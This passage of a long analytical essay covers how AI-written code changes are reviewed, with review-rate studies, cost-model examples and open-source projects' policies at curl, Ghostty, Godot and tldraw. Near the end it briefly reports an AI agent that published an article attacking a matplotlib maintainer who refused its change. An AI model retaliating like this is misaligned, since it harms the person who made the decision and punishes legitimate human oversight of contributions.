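One participant in 2024 compared detecting malicious changes to the halting problem. The comparison has the same limits as Rice's theorem. It also leaves out the author's intent, which determines whether a change is malicious but has no bearing on whether a program halts. Even a perfect analysis of what the club program's twelve lines do could not show whether their author intended harm.

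A participant in March 2025 suggested looking at everything a contributor has done over time, which provides more evidence than a single change. A contributor's history helped very little in the Minnesota case, because the deliberate patches came from invented people with no history, and the group's real history made its later honest patches look worse than they were. In the XZ Utils case, the attacker's history looked reassuring for as long as the attacker needed to be trusted. Participants in September 2025 mentioned more specific signals, such as changes at unusual hours, changes to unexpected files, or a sudden switch of the keys that a contributor uses to prove their identity. These signals seem more likely to expose somebody who has taken over another person's account than somebody who has patiently used the same account from the start.

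Some practitioners no longer try to tell well-meaning contributors from malicious ones. In March 2025 one told Lin and colleagues of a policy of assuming that any change might be malicious, and others agreed. If that meant a full search for hidden flaws every time, even a trusted colleague's change would take about ten times as much work to handle, by the cost model's figures. A less demanding version is to put every change through the same fixed checks, even when the contributor has a long record of useful work.

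Two-person review is one such check, and participants at all three meetings raised it. With it, fooling or becoming one maintainer is no longer enough to get a malicious change accepted. However, many projects don't have a second maintainer. The second approval also has to come from somebody the project knows, since "Lena Brandt" was a second person who approved of a change.

Practitioners also turned to sandboxing, which means running code in isolation so that it can't reach the rest of the system. This limits the damage from a flaw that reviewers miss, though it doesn't make the flaw easier to find. In the cost model, cutting the possible loss from a hostile change by 90% shortens the best review time for a stranger's change from 11.5 hours to 1.8. Making hostile authors a tenth as common would save the same amount of time. Participants in 2024 warned that sandboxing works badly for programming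 languages that let a program create and run new code while running, and participants in September 2025 warned that such safeguards can be hard to scale.

The September 2025 meeting also produced a suggestion that doesn't require reviewers to judge intent. They could look at what a change newly allows a program to do, such as opening files, starting other programs or using the network. If a fix for leap-year reminders began sending data to an unfamiliar address, the maintainer would have good reason to refuse it, whether the author was malicious or had copied the wrong example. This check would not catch the double charge, because the club program already had permission to charge its members.

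## Surveys and records of how AI-written changes are reviewed

Most agent-written changes probably come from people who simply want a program to work better. GitHub and many companies record who reviewed each change, when, and what they wrote. Researchers have used these records, along with surveys, to examine the common claim that judging code has become the bottleneck now that AI can write it in minutes. If the claim is true, changes should either pile up awaiting review or get through with less scrutiny.

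### Whether anybody looked

In mid-2025, open-source projects merged more than half of their agent-written changes without human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, roughly the usual figure for human-written changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found this trend in the full histories of a sample of public GitHub projects. They think developers were at first willing to merge an agent's work unchecked, but later began to review it much as they review each other's.

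Other counts differ a good deal. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, reports a much smaller gap between AI-written changes and others. The share with a formal review by a second person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people whose work gets little review and had little to do with AI authorship.

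Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agent-written changes several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less, even per line of code. If the difficulty of judging these changes were delaying them, we would expect the opposite. But figures for merged changes leave out any that are still waiting or that contributors gave up on. They also count a ten-second approval as a review, so we can learn little from rising review coverage about how much judging takes place.

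### The person who asked for the change

Suppose the maintainer of the club program asks an AI system to fix the leap-year bug, reads the resulting twelve lines and merges them. If the AI system counts as the author, someone else has reviewed the change. But if it counts as a tool, like a text editor, the maintainer is the author and has merged their own work without review.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the invoking developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

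Suppose, for example, that out of 100 agent-written changes, nobody reads 15, only the person who asked for them reads 40, and somebody else reads 45. Suppose also that somebody other than the author reads 70 of 100 human-written changes. The rate of independent review for the agent's work is then 85% if the person who asked for a change counts as an independent reviewer and 45% if not, so it could be above or below the human rate of 70%.

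The right definition depends on the purpose. The person who asked for the change reads the code for the first time, as a reviewer would, and can catch plain errors. But they also decided what to ask for, so a maintainer who has forgotten the 1 March billing rule will leave it out of the request and won't think of it when reading the result. If the person who asked is hostile, their reading doesn't protect the project. A project that wants protection against its contributors' mistakes and bad motives should therefore count as reviewers only people who had no part in producing the change.

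### Reviewers with more practice

Even independent reviewers may look less closely as they get used to agent-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all, over about seven months in 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested further work fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.

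Reviewers left an average of 1.01 comments on particular lines per review in the first tenth of their experience and 0.79 in the last tenth. The changes stayed about the same size, so easier tasks don't obviously explain the drop. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved human-written changes more often than agent-written ones (37.8% versus 30.7%), but by June they approved agent-written ones about ten percentage points more often.

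Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the code deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve more, or approving may have become a habit. They favour habit, largely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will write fewer comments and approve more often, whether because of careless reading or better code. The AI systems received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Comments are also a rough measure of attention. According to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which studies the same collection of changes, the median comment on a line is 11 words long, and about a quarter have five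 words or fewer.

The median time from opening a change to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think this was mostly waiting rather than reading. If so, it is some evidence of a queue, though people may also have been in no hurry to review routine agent-written changes.

Agarwal and colleagues found that human oversight was growing, and they contrast this with the weakening oversight that Yu and colleagues found. The two findings can both be right, because Yu and colleagues studied how people reviewed changes once they had decided to look, and their data ended in about July 2025, roughly when the share of changes that nobody reviewed began to fall in Agarwal and colleagues' data. Projects may have started reviewing more of their agent-written changes while giving each one less attention.

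### Load, polish and lost purpose

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that studies based on records of clicks and comments offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. For the second part of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues therefore studied what programmers write about reviewing. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, took a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, and had an AI system label the claims in them. They then combined these claims by hand into a theory of how AI affects review.

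According to the theory, AI lets each developer produce more changes while the number of reviewers stays the same, so reviewers skim. Many also lose the motivation to review well, especially if reading other people's output replaces programming.

In the cost model, a longer queue makes each hour of reviewing more valuable, because an hour spent on one change is taken from the others. A sensible reviewer therefore spends less time on each change. If the value of an hour doubles from 100 to 200, the best review time for a good-faith contributor's change falls from 1.15 hours to 0.8, and the share of defects that the reviewer misses doubles from 10% to 20%. If the number of changes also doubles, the project merges four times as many defects.

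AI-written code also tends to look clean and conventional, which practitioners say makes reviewers less vigilant. As one put it, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones." Tidy code, like a fluent description, used to suggest a careful author, but it no longer does. The reviewer therefore faces a mistake that looks right, as with a hostile contributor's change, even though nobody meant to hide it.

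Scepticism counteracts the effect of polished code on reviewers. Practitioners who distrust AI-written code say that they read it more closely, find more problems and take longer. One said they treat it like the work of a confident but only moderately competent junior programmer. These accounts agree with the experiments on security instructions, though those experiments didn't make reviewers distrust the author.

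The last of these causes is lost purpose. Reviewers normally check code against what its author was trying to do. If no person decided why the code should be the way it is, reviewers have to infer a purpose from the code and judge the code against that. This is slow, and it can go wrong because a purpose inferred from faulty code may include the fault.

When the maintainer of the club program asked why the date should be 28 February, the contributor could explain because she had thought about it. Someone who had submitted an AI system's fix unread could only have passed the question on to the system. It would probably have given a reason, but the maintainer couldn't have known whether anyone had considered the alternative. Whoever asks for a change can partly avoid this problem by writing down what it is for and which choices they made, which is quick if they have actually made them.

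Agarwal and colleagues also describe how light reviewing can weaken later reviews. People learn a program partly by reviewing changes to it, so those who skim one change know less when they review the next. In the club program, for example, they might not know about the 1 March billing rule.

Agarwal and colleagues call this a proposed theory and say they have not validated it. It rests on what people say happens. Some of the documents may be AI-written, and others come from companies that sell reviewing tools. People who are fed up with reviewing may be more likely to post about it. The documents show that many practitioners believe reviewing has become the bottleneck, and they suggest mechanisms worth testing, but we can't use them to estimate how large any of the effects are.

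### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements come from one mid-sized software firm, whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their monthly merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the firm and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

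The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

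Percentages hide how much the reviewers were still doing. The table turns them into rough numbers, starting from 100 changes.

| Human review received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| none | 11 | 99 |
| total | 100 | 310 |

By this calculation, people commented on two thirds more changes than before. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each person commented on only slightly more changes on average. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work. The company handled the rest of the increase by approving changes without comment and by merging nine times as many changes that no human had reviewed.

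This is good evidence that judging had become a bottleneck, at least when judging means that a person reads the code and comments on it. As expected with a bottleneck, scrutiny fell and the careful reviews that remained got slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge or closure. This threshold was near 114 hours at the peak and still around 73 in 2026.

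Individual changes that the company attributed to AI also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. However, the elapsed time includes hours when nobody was reviewing, and developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to judge for reasons other than size.

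Open-source records are less consistent. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes by four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones, but Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion. The same paper found that agents' changes merged faster, and suggests they may be narrower in scope. The company figures are a fairer comparison because they compare each author's AI-written changes with that author's other work, but they come from one firm with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

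### What a flat revert rate can show

If the code had stayed just as good, it would matter less that people were reading less. The share of changes that were reverts, or rollbacks, fell slightly, and this is better evidence of quality than the company's merge rate. The merge rate also fell slightly, from 91% to 85% of changes, but it is weak evidence of quality because a more lenient reviewer merges more.

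A stable revert rate is evidence against a sudden increase in changes that visibly break things, because the company would have had to revert them. It could also mean that human reviewers had never prevented many such failures. Few of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted concerned defects, so a company could lose many review comments without losing many bug reports.

However, people revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that removing the change is the best remedy. A maintainer might notice the double charge and trace it to the change but still not revert it, because they could correct the billing rule and keep the leap-year fix. Poor readability doesn't usually lead to a revert either, and a hostile contributor's backdoor won't lead to one while it stays hidden.

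Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 defects that show up within days and 50 that stay hidden. Careful reviewers catch 40 of the visible defects and 20 of the hidden ones, so the project later reverts ten changes and keeps 30 hidden defects. Then automated checks replace most of the reading. They also catch 40 visible defects, but only five hidden ones. The project still reverts ten changes, but it now keeps 45 hidden defects instead of 30.

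He and colleagues looked for subtler damage by checking whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project in the week after their AI-written change was merged than in the week after one written without AI. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so people who used AI seem to have been busier in general. The test can't link a fix to the change that caused the bug, and it doesn't count repairs by anyone else.

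At the usage levels of April 2026, however, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Developers might have been clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written code, and the researchers couldn't tell which without the company's bug reports. AI tools also give changes more standardized titles, which makes fixes easier to count and may account for part of the increase. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly and that they can't rule out slower harm, and the data support little more than that.

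All of this also happened among employees, who have more to lose than strangers, so the flat revert rate is almost no evidence of what would happen if a project merged strangers' changes without reading them.

### From lines of code to releases

If reviewers are a bottleneck across the industry, much more code should lead to only a little more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting successive generations of tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases (published versions of a program) by 30%.

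The 180% figure, unlike the 30%, includes agents that work unattended, for which Demirer and colleagues report no effect on releases. Without those agents, coding activity rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

The figures for each stage of the work show more clearly where the gains disappear. The table shows the effect of agents that work alongside a developer. A commit is a saved set of edits.

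| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| lines of code changed | 741% |
| files changed | 187% |
| commits | 109% |
| pull requests created | 65% |
| projects contributed to | 26% |
| releases | 20% |

Most of the increase in output disappears before review. Developers changed more than eight times as many lines but submitted only 65% more pull requests. Some of the difference arises because AI systems write wordier code, and developers may also have discarded or combined much of the output. Review can affect only the later drop, from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases. Testing, packaging and decisions about what to publish can also contribute to that drop, and each release can contain more changes than before.

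Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, including the review of pull requests. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that AI output replaces human work rather poorly in their model. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort, and higher values mean that either can more easily replace the other. But they infer the bottlenecks from the shrinking gains and didn't measure review time. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer said some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI isn't good at. Such tasks needn't involve judging code.

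Low demand may also limit how much software is released. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not. A company has little reason to release another product if it expects few customers, however quickly its engineers can review the code. The study is therefore good evidence that writing code is no longer the main constraint on finished software, but only moderate evidence that review has become the main constraint.

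### Time spent reviewing, by developers' own account

In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners recruited through 56 open-source communities. Among those who often or always used AI for their work, 84.3% said it had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code.

This kind of figure includes everyone whose reviewing time stayed the same, so it doesn't show that AI has increased the burden of review. A more direct measure is the share of respondents who said they were contributing to more reviews, which was 25.1% among frequent users and 9.8% among the others. About three quarters of frequent users therefore reported no increase, although 72.7% said they changed more lines of code per day. For most of them, AI seems to have sped up writing code but not judging it, so review could become a bottleneck later even if it isn't one yet.

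The survey relies on people's impressions, and developers who use AI often may differ from the rest in other ways. The written answers are still useful for comparing judging with writing. One respondent complained that "sometimes you spend more time reviewing than if you had written it yourself." Another reported spending more time on projects than before, but far less than creating everything by hand would have taken.

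Both experiences can be accurate, partly because reviewing a colleague's AI output differs from reviewing one's own. Developers who check code they asked for already know its purpose, and they have saved time by having AI write it. A colleague who reviews the same code has to work out its purpose and hasn't saved any time. Afroz and colleagues write that AI "shifts effort" to reviewing other people's output instead of reducing the total. One respondent described coworkers who produced documents and code faster with AI while everyone else spent disproportionately longer reviewing and correcting them.

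## How open-source projects respond when contributions cost almost nothing

Strangers can send an open-source project as many changes as they like, and the project can't tell them to submit less when its reviewers fall behind, as a company can with its engineers. Until recently, the work of writing a change limited how many arrived. Several projects have now made rules to replace that limit.

### Effort as a filter

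GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how the effort required used to limit contributions. When projects ran on mailing lists, a newcomer had to learn the customs, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This didn't guarantee good code, but it meant that most contributors were really interested in the project. It also kept people out, and GitHub and many projects spent years making it easier to contribute. AI systems have now removed most of the remaining effort for contributors, but not for reviewers.

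An invented example shows how this affects a maintainer. Suppose 100 people want to contribute to a project. Twenty know the program well, and each has an 80% chance of producing an acceptable change. The other 80 each have a 10% chance. Everyone thinks having a change accepted is worth four hours of effort, so submitting one is worth an average of 3.2 hours to each of the twenty and 24 minutes to each of the rest.

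If a change takes two hours to write, only 20 of the 100 people submit one. The maintainer reviews 20 changes and finds 16 acceptable, which is 1.25 reviews for each acceptable change. If an AI system cuts the writing time to six minutes, all 100 people submit a change. The maintainer then reviews 100 changes and finds 24 acceptable, or about 4.2 reviews for each. The eight additional acceptable changes require 80 additional reviews.

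The 80 are careless contributors who submit because trying takes almost no effort, and nobody in the example is hostile. The example assumes that people know their chances. Someone who wrongly believes that an AI system's fix is 80% likely to succeed would submit it even if it took two hours. Steve Ruiz, who founded the whiteboard toolkit tldraw, seems to have met many such people. He told LeadDev (*Open source has a big AI slop problem*, 2026) that he thinks most of the poor changes he received came from misguided students.

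### Who benefits from a review

Open-source projects were short of reviewers long before AI could write code. In 2007 Neil Drumm, a developer of the website software Drupal, wrote that there are more patches than reviews because writing a patch solves your own problem, while reviewing one solves somebody else's (quoted in Augustin, 2007).

Another developer, Johan Forngren, proposed that everyone should review one patch for each patch they submit. Augustin liked the idea as a voluntary rule. The number of reviews would then grow with the number of patches. In the example, though, 80 of the 100 reviewers can rarely write an acceptable change themselves, and they could have an AI system write their reviews too.

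The rewards are still uneven. GitHub notes that the contributor may get credit and visibility, while the maintainer gets more code to look after. It wants to give more recognition to work other than writing code, and cites WordPress, which credits people for testing and for documenting how to reproduce bugs. Godot (2026), a game engine project, calls review its largest bottleneck and says that people who choose to review should feel their time is well spent.

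For many maintainers, part of the reward of reviewing code is teaching someone who may later help. Careless use of AI takes that away. The *AI policy* of webpack, a tool that packages code for websites, says that passing a maintainer's feedback to a language model doesn't help anyone grow. The contributor doesn't learn from the feedback, and the model may not retain it.

### False alarms at curl, then true ones

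curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Until January 2026 it had a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. A report isn't a code change, but it gives the maintainers a similar job. An outsider makes a claim about the code, perhaps without having checked it, and somebody who knows the program has to find out whether it is true.

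Confirming a real flaw is usually quick if the report includes a reproducer, a small program that triggers it. In September 2026, curl's security team confirmed one of the project's worst flaws in years within hours of receiving such a report, according to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*. A false report has no working reproducer, so the maintainer must keep looking until satisfied that nothing is wrong. GitHub says each of the AI-generated reports to curl took hours to validate.

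curl's bug bounty paid about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. In an early tally, *curl bug-bounty stats*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, counted 73 real vulnerabilities among 477 reports (about 15%), or one for every six or seven reports the team read. By mid-2025, he told LeadDev, about 5% were genuine, or one in 20. Only seven people review the reports. RubyGems, which distributes software written in Ruby, had a similar problem and went months without a valid report. Reviewing its reports used to take about 15 minutes a week and could now fill a day.

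curl ended the bounty at the end of January. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed "too strong incentives" to make up problems "in bad faith". Someone who invents a flaw for the money may not want to harm the program, but is not just careless either.

The example suggests why removing a reward can help. At six minutes per submission, the 80 careless contributors stop once an acceptance is worth less than an hour of their time, while the 20 capable ones continue until it is worth less than seven and a half minutes. So people who report flaws because they use the program or enjoy the puzzle should keep reporting them after those who were guessing have stopped.

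Reports fell sharply in February. But as Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *curl security moves again*, the project had also moved its reporting from a site called HackerOne to GitHub, and people might not have found the new address. In March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the reports returned, this time of good quality. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. According to a summary of the same post, the confirmed share was back at 15 to 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the bounty may not fully explain the better reports, since the AI systems had improved too.

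Better reports created more work. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, about double the rate of 2025, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, described spending almost all his days on them. The maintainer's workload would also grow in the example if better tools gave all 100 people an 80% chance of success. Finding an acceptable change would again take 1.25 reviews, but the maintainer would have 100 changes to review instead of 20. Filtering out bad contributions would not reduce the number of good ones to review.

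The reports also took time from code review. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, Stenberg apologised for not having merged more of the waiting code changes. Throughout July, the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports and used some of the time to review the changes that had piled up. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited from it.

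Since October 26, the curl project has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work per report.

In November the curl project received 45 reports at once from an Anthropic service it had signed up for, which scans open-source programs for flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five confirmed vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and three reports that described no bug. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but most were problems no user had ever run into. The maintainers had to work through all 45 to learn that, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

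### Disclosure and bans

Many projects ask contributors to say whether they used AI. With this request alone, all 100 people in the example still submit, because ticking a box takes only a second. Their answers could help the maintainer decide what to read first, if they are honest.

Contributors have little reason to admit that they used AI. Stenberg added a question about it to curl's reporting form, and LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped disclosing it. Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, told Santra (2026) that maintainers examine a change more closely when its author discloses AI use, because they "mechanically trust it less". This suggests why people hide it, since disclosure brings a longer wait and more questions.

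Godot merged about 3,700 changes over its last two release cycles before mid-2026, and contributors disclosed AI use in 47 of them (1.3%). Some of the 47 were Verschelde's experiments. We can't tell from this figure whether few contributors used AI, few disclosed it, or few who disclosed it got their changes merged.

Ghostty, a terminal program (a window for typing commands to a computer), goes further. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, explained in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026) that AI had removed the "effort-based backpressure" on poor contributions, and guessed that the project now received ten times as many of them. Ghostty already required outsiders to disclose their AI tools. Since January 2026, outsiders may use AI only on problems the maintainers have accepted as worth solving, and the project bans people who send bad AI-generated work. The maintainers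 are exempt and use AI daily.

A ban penalizes failure, which separates the two groups in the example better than a fee for submitting would. When a change takes six minutes, a careless contributor gains an average of 18 minutes per submission. The maintainer refuses 90% of these submissions, so a penalty of just over 20 minutes per refusal would make submitting pointless. The capable contributors rarely fail, so they would keep submitting even if the penalty were 15 hours per refusal.

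However, a banned contributor can open another account, usually in less than 20 minutes. At curl, Stenberg banned reporters for using AI, but they could come back the next day under a new name. Publishing their reports to shame them worked somewhat better, but not well enough for the project to keep its bounty.

### Proof of understanding, and a maintainer's word

Ghostty's most important rule is that contributors must understand their code well enough to explain, without an AI tool, what a change does and how it affects the rest of the program. They may use AI to write the code and to learn how it works. Under this rule, the contributor of the club program's leap-year fix would have needed to know what else relies on the anniversary routine, which could have exposed the double charge.

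The rule addresses the right problem, because understanding a change still takes effort even when writing it doesn't. If understanding it takes half an hour, a submission in the example takes 36 minutes in total. A submission is worth 24 minutes to the 80 careless contributors and 3.2 hours to the twenty, so any total between those figures restores the old filter.

A maintainer still has to find out whether the contributor has done the work. Asking questions also takes the maintainer's time, and the contributor can paste them into a chatbot. As a quicker test, Stenberg suggests opening security reports with a brief, human-written explanation of the flaw. He calls this a reality check for the reporter, since anyone who can't write one doesn't understand the flaw well enough. But an AI system can write a convincing opening paragraph, so the test mainly helps reporters who want to know whether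 they are ready to submit.

Ghostty also requires new contributors to get a maintainer's approval before they submit any code. Contributors post a short request explaining, in their own words, what they want to change and why. If a maintainer vouches for them, they can submit changes. Otherwise, software closes any changes they submit. People who contributed before the rule existed had to apply too. Hashimoto has published the system as a tool called Vouch for other projects to use.

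Suppose reading a request takes two minutes and reviewing a change takes 20. All 100 people apply, and the maintainer approves 18 of the capable contributors and 20 of the careless ones. The maintainer then spends 16 hours to get about 16 acceptable changes, or 59 minutes each, compared with 83 minutes each when reviewing everything. If applicants write their own requests and spend half an hour doing so, the 80 careless contributors don't apply, and the time per acceptable change falls to 28 minutes. More of the time saved therefore comes from the effort required of applicants than from the maintainer's skill in judging requests. The saving from applicants' effort is lost if they have an AI system write their requests.

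Vouching also makes bans work better, because a banned contributor who opens a new account needs a new approval. Ghostty keeps a public list of people it has denounced for repeatedly sending poor work, so that other projects can block them too. This raises the penalty well above 20 minutes for anyone who uses their real name, but one maintainer's harsh judgement can also get a beginner blocked by other projects.

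Neither system reveals much about a contributor's intent, and the XZ Utils attacker would probably have had no trouble getting a maintainer to vouch for them. Linuxiac's *Ghostty Developer Loses Confidence in GitHub’s Reliability* reports that Ghostty later decided to leave GitHub because of outages, not because of its contributors.

### Small changes first, or none at all

Godot's maintainers had a more ordinary problem with intent. In February 2026 Verschelde described second-guessing every change from a newcomer, several times a day. One question he listed was whether code was wrong because an AI system had written it or because an inexperienced person had made an honest mistake (GamingOnLinux, 2026). The answer affects whether a maintainer should spend time helping the author, though not whether the project should merge the code.

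On June 30 Godot announced stricter rules for contributors. According to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot will no longer accept AI-authored code contributions*, the new rules forbid AI-written code, changes submitted by AI agents, and AI-generated text in messages between people. Anyone with three or fewer merged changes needs permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. Godot wants newcomers to start with bug fixes and documentation.

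The ban on AI-written code has the same weakness as disclosure, since maintainers can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a change. The limit on newcomers avoids this problem because anybody can count merged changes. It doesn't stop the 80 careless contributors from submitting, but it can make each bad submission faster to reject. A maintainer can close an uninvited new feature without reading it, and a small bug fix usually takes less time to judge.

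tldraw closed its doors instead. In *Stay away from my trash!* (2026), Ruiz explains why it would start to close outsiders' changes automatically. The code he was receiving looked good and passed the tests, and his team had merged some of it. Then he noticed that the authors ignored the project's template, had sent dozens of changes to dozens of other projects, and often never signed the licence agreement that would have let tldraw use their work. It is odd to put that much effort into a change and then not sign a form, so he concluded that they hadn't put in much effort.

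Ruiz caused some of the strangest submissions himself. He had a tool that used AI to turn his hasty notes into polished bug reports, and it sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. His old notes had been too rough for anyone to act on, but the new reports looked professional, so outsiders gave them to their own AI systems and sent him fixes for imaginary bugs. Someone writing a fix by hand would have had to read the report first and decide whether it made sense, but nobody had done that for these submissions.

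Ruiz doesn't object to AI-written code, which his own team also writes, but he asks why he should want a stranger to write code when writing it has become the easy part. The example gives his argument some support. At 20 minutes per review, the maintainer spends 25 minutes for each acceptable outside change when only capable people submit, and 83 minutes when everyone does. If the maintainer can produce and check the same change with an AI system in half an hour, relying on outsiders used to save 5 minutes per change and now takes 53 minutes longer. Ruiz still wants outsiders to report problems and discuss designs.

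Other projects have set different limits on who can contribute. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* announces that the note-taking project will close newcomers' changes without review because it lacks the capacity. Someone who had contributed for a year had to ask whether they counted as new. In June 2026 Documenso, a tool for signing documents, stopped merging outside changes except those from a few trusted people. Its *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) gives a different reason, which is that attacks through contributed software have become worse. Of the remedies discussed here, only closing a project to strangers works against both careless and hostile ones, because maintainers don't have to tell them apart.

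Ruiz had to write a script to stop accepting outside changes, but by February 2026 GitHub let projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or switch them off. It also planned to let maintainers delete abusive pull requests. It was considering automated sorting by a project's own guidelines, and a rule that every change must refer to an existing report of the problem. Changes meant to fix tldraw's imaginary bugs would have met that rule, because those bugs had been reported. All these controls are optional, so each project decides how open to be to outside contributions.

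Maintainers who refuse a change can also face retaliation. In early 2026 a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, refused a change from an AI agent, and the agent then published an article attacking the maintainer. A disappointed person could do the same, but writing the article might take an evening, and the effort required used to limit reprisals as well as patches. Closing a change automatically under a published rule may be safer for maintainers, because the author then has no individual to blame.

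### Whom the barriers keep out

GitHub says that most contributors act in good faith, and that restrictions can hurt honest first-time contributors most. Ruiz was once one of them. When he submitted new arrowheads to the drawing program Excalidraw, its maintainers closed his change because he hadn't discussed the idea first. He then worked through several rounds of design with them and got a later version merged. Under the rule he has now adopted for tldraw, an equally persistent beginner could join the discussion but not submit the code.

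The effort filter had the advantage of depending only on what people were willing to do. Vouching and limits based on past changes favour people the maintainers already know. LeadDev warns that a network of trust could harm junior developers at a time when they already struggle to get started. Stenberg has also rejected asking reporters for a deposit, because he thinks open source should stay accessible to everyone. Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026) objects that contributing had become steadily easier for twenty years until projects began to add these barriers. Continue makes AI coding tools and so has an interest in the matter, but its description seems fair.

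Keeping newcomers out can also worsen the shortage of reviewers. If one of the twenty capable contributors had gone on to become a maintainer who reviewed two changes a week, that person would have done about 100 reviews in a year, as many as the whole flood in the example required. Godot says it wants barriers that don't keep out future maintainers, which is a good reason to limit newcomers, as it does, rather than exclude them entirely. Hashimoto offers to help beginners who put AI aside while they learn.

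Projects that banned AI outright would also lose useful work. Stenberg estimates that AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of their findings were real vulnerabilities. But curl wanted these results and had people who could judge them, so its experience is weaker evidence about what strangers send uninvited.

There is little data on how newcomers fare under the new rules. The fall in merged changes from one-time contributors in 2025 came before most of those rules. curl, which restricts who may report flaws more than who may submit code, still attracts new contributors. Of the 43 authors whose changes went into release 8.22.0, completed in the summer of 2026, 29 were contributing code for the first time. curl doesn't report how many newcomers tried and failed, so these figures don't give an acceptance rate. Stenberg told LeadDev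 that slop has been less of a problem among curl's code changes than among its security reports. He suspects this is because curl has extensive tests and its maintainers ignore changes that fail them.

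## Whether tests, proofs and AI reviewers make judging cheap too

curl's maintainers can ignore any change that fails the project's tests, so a computer turns away some of the poor work before a person reads it. If computers could do the rest of the judging too, it would matter much less that AI systems write changes faster than people can read them. Projects already use tests for part of this work, and some also use mathematical proofs or AI reviewers.

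### What a passed test shows

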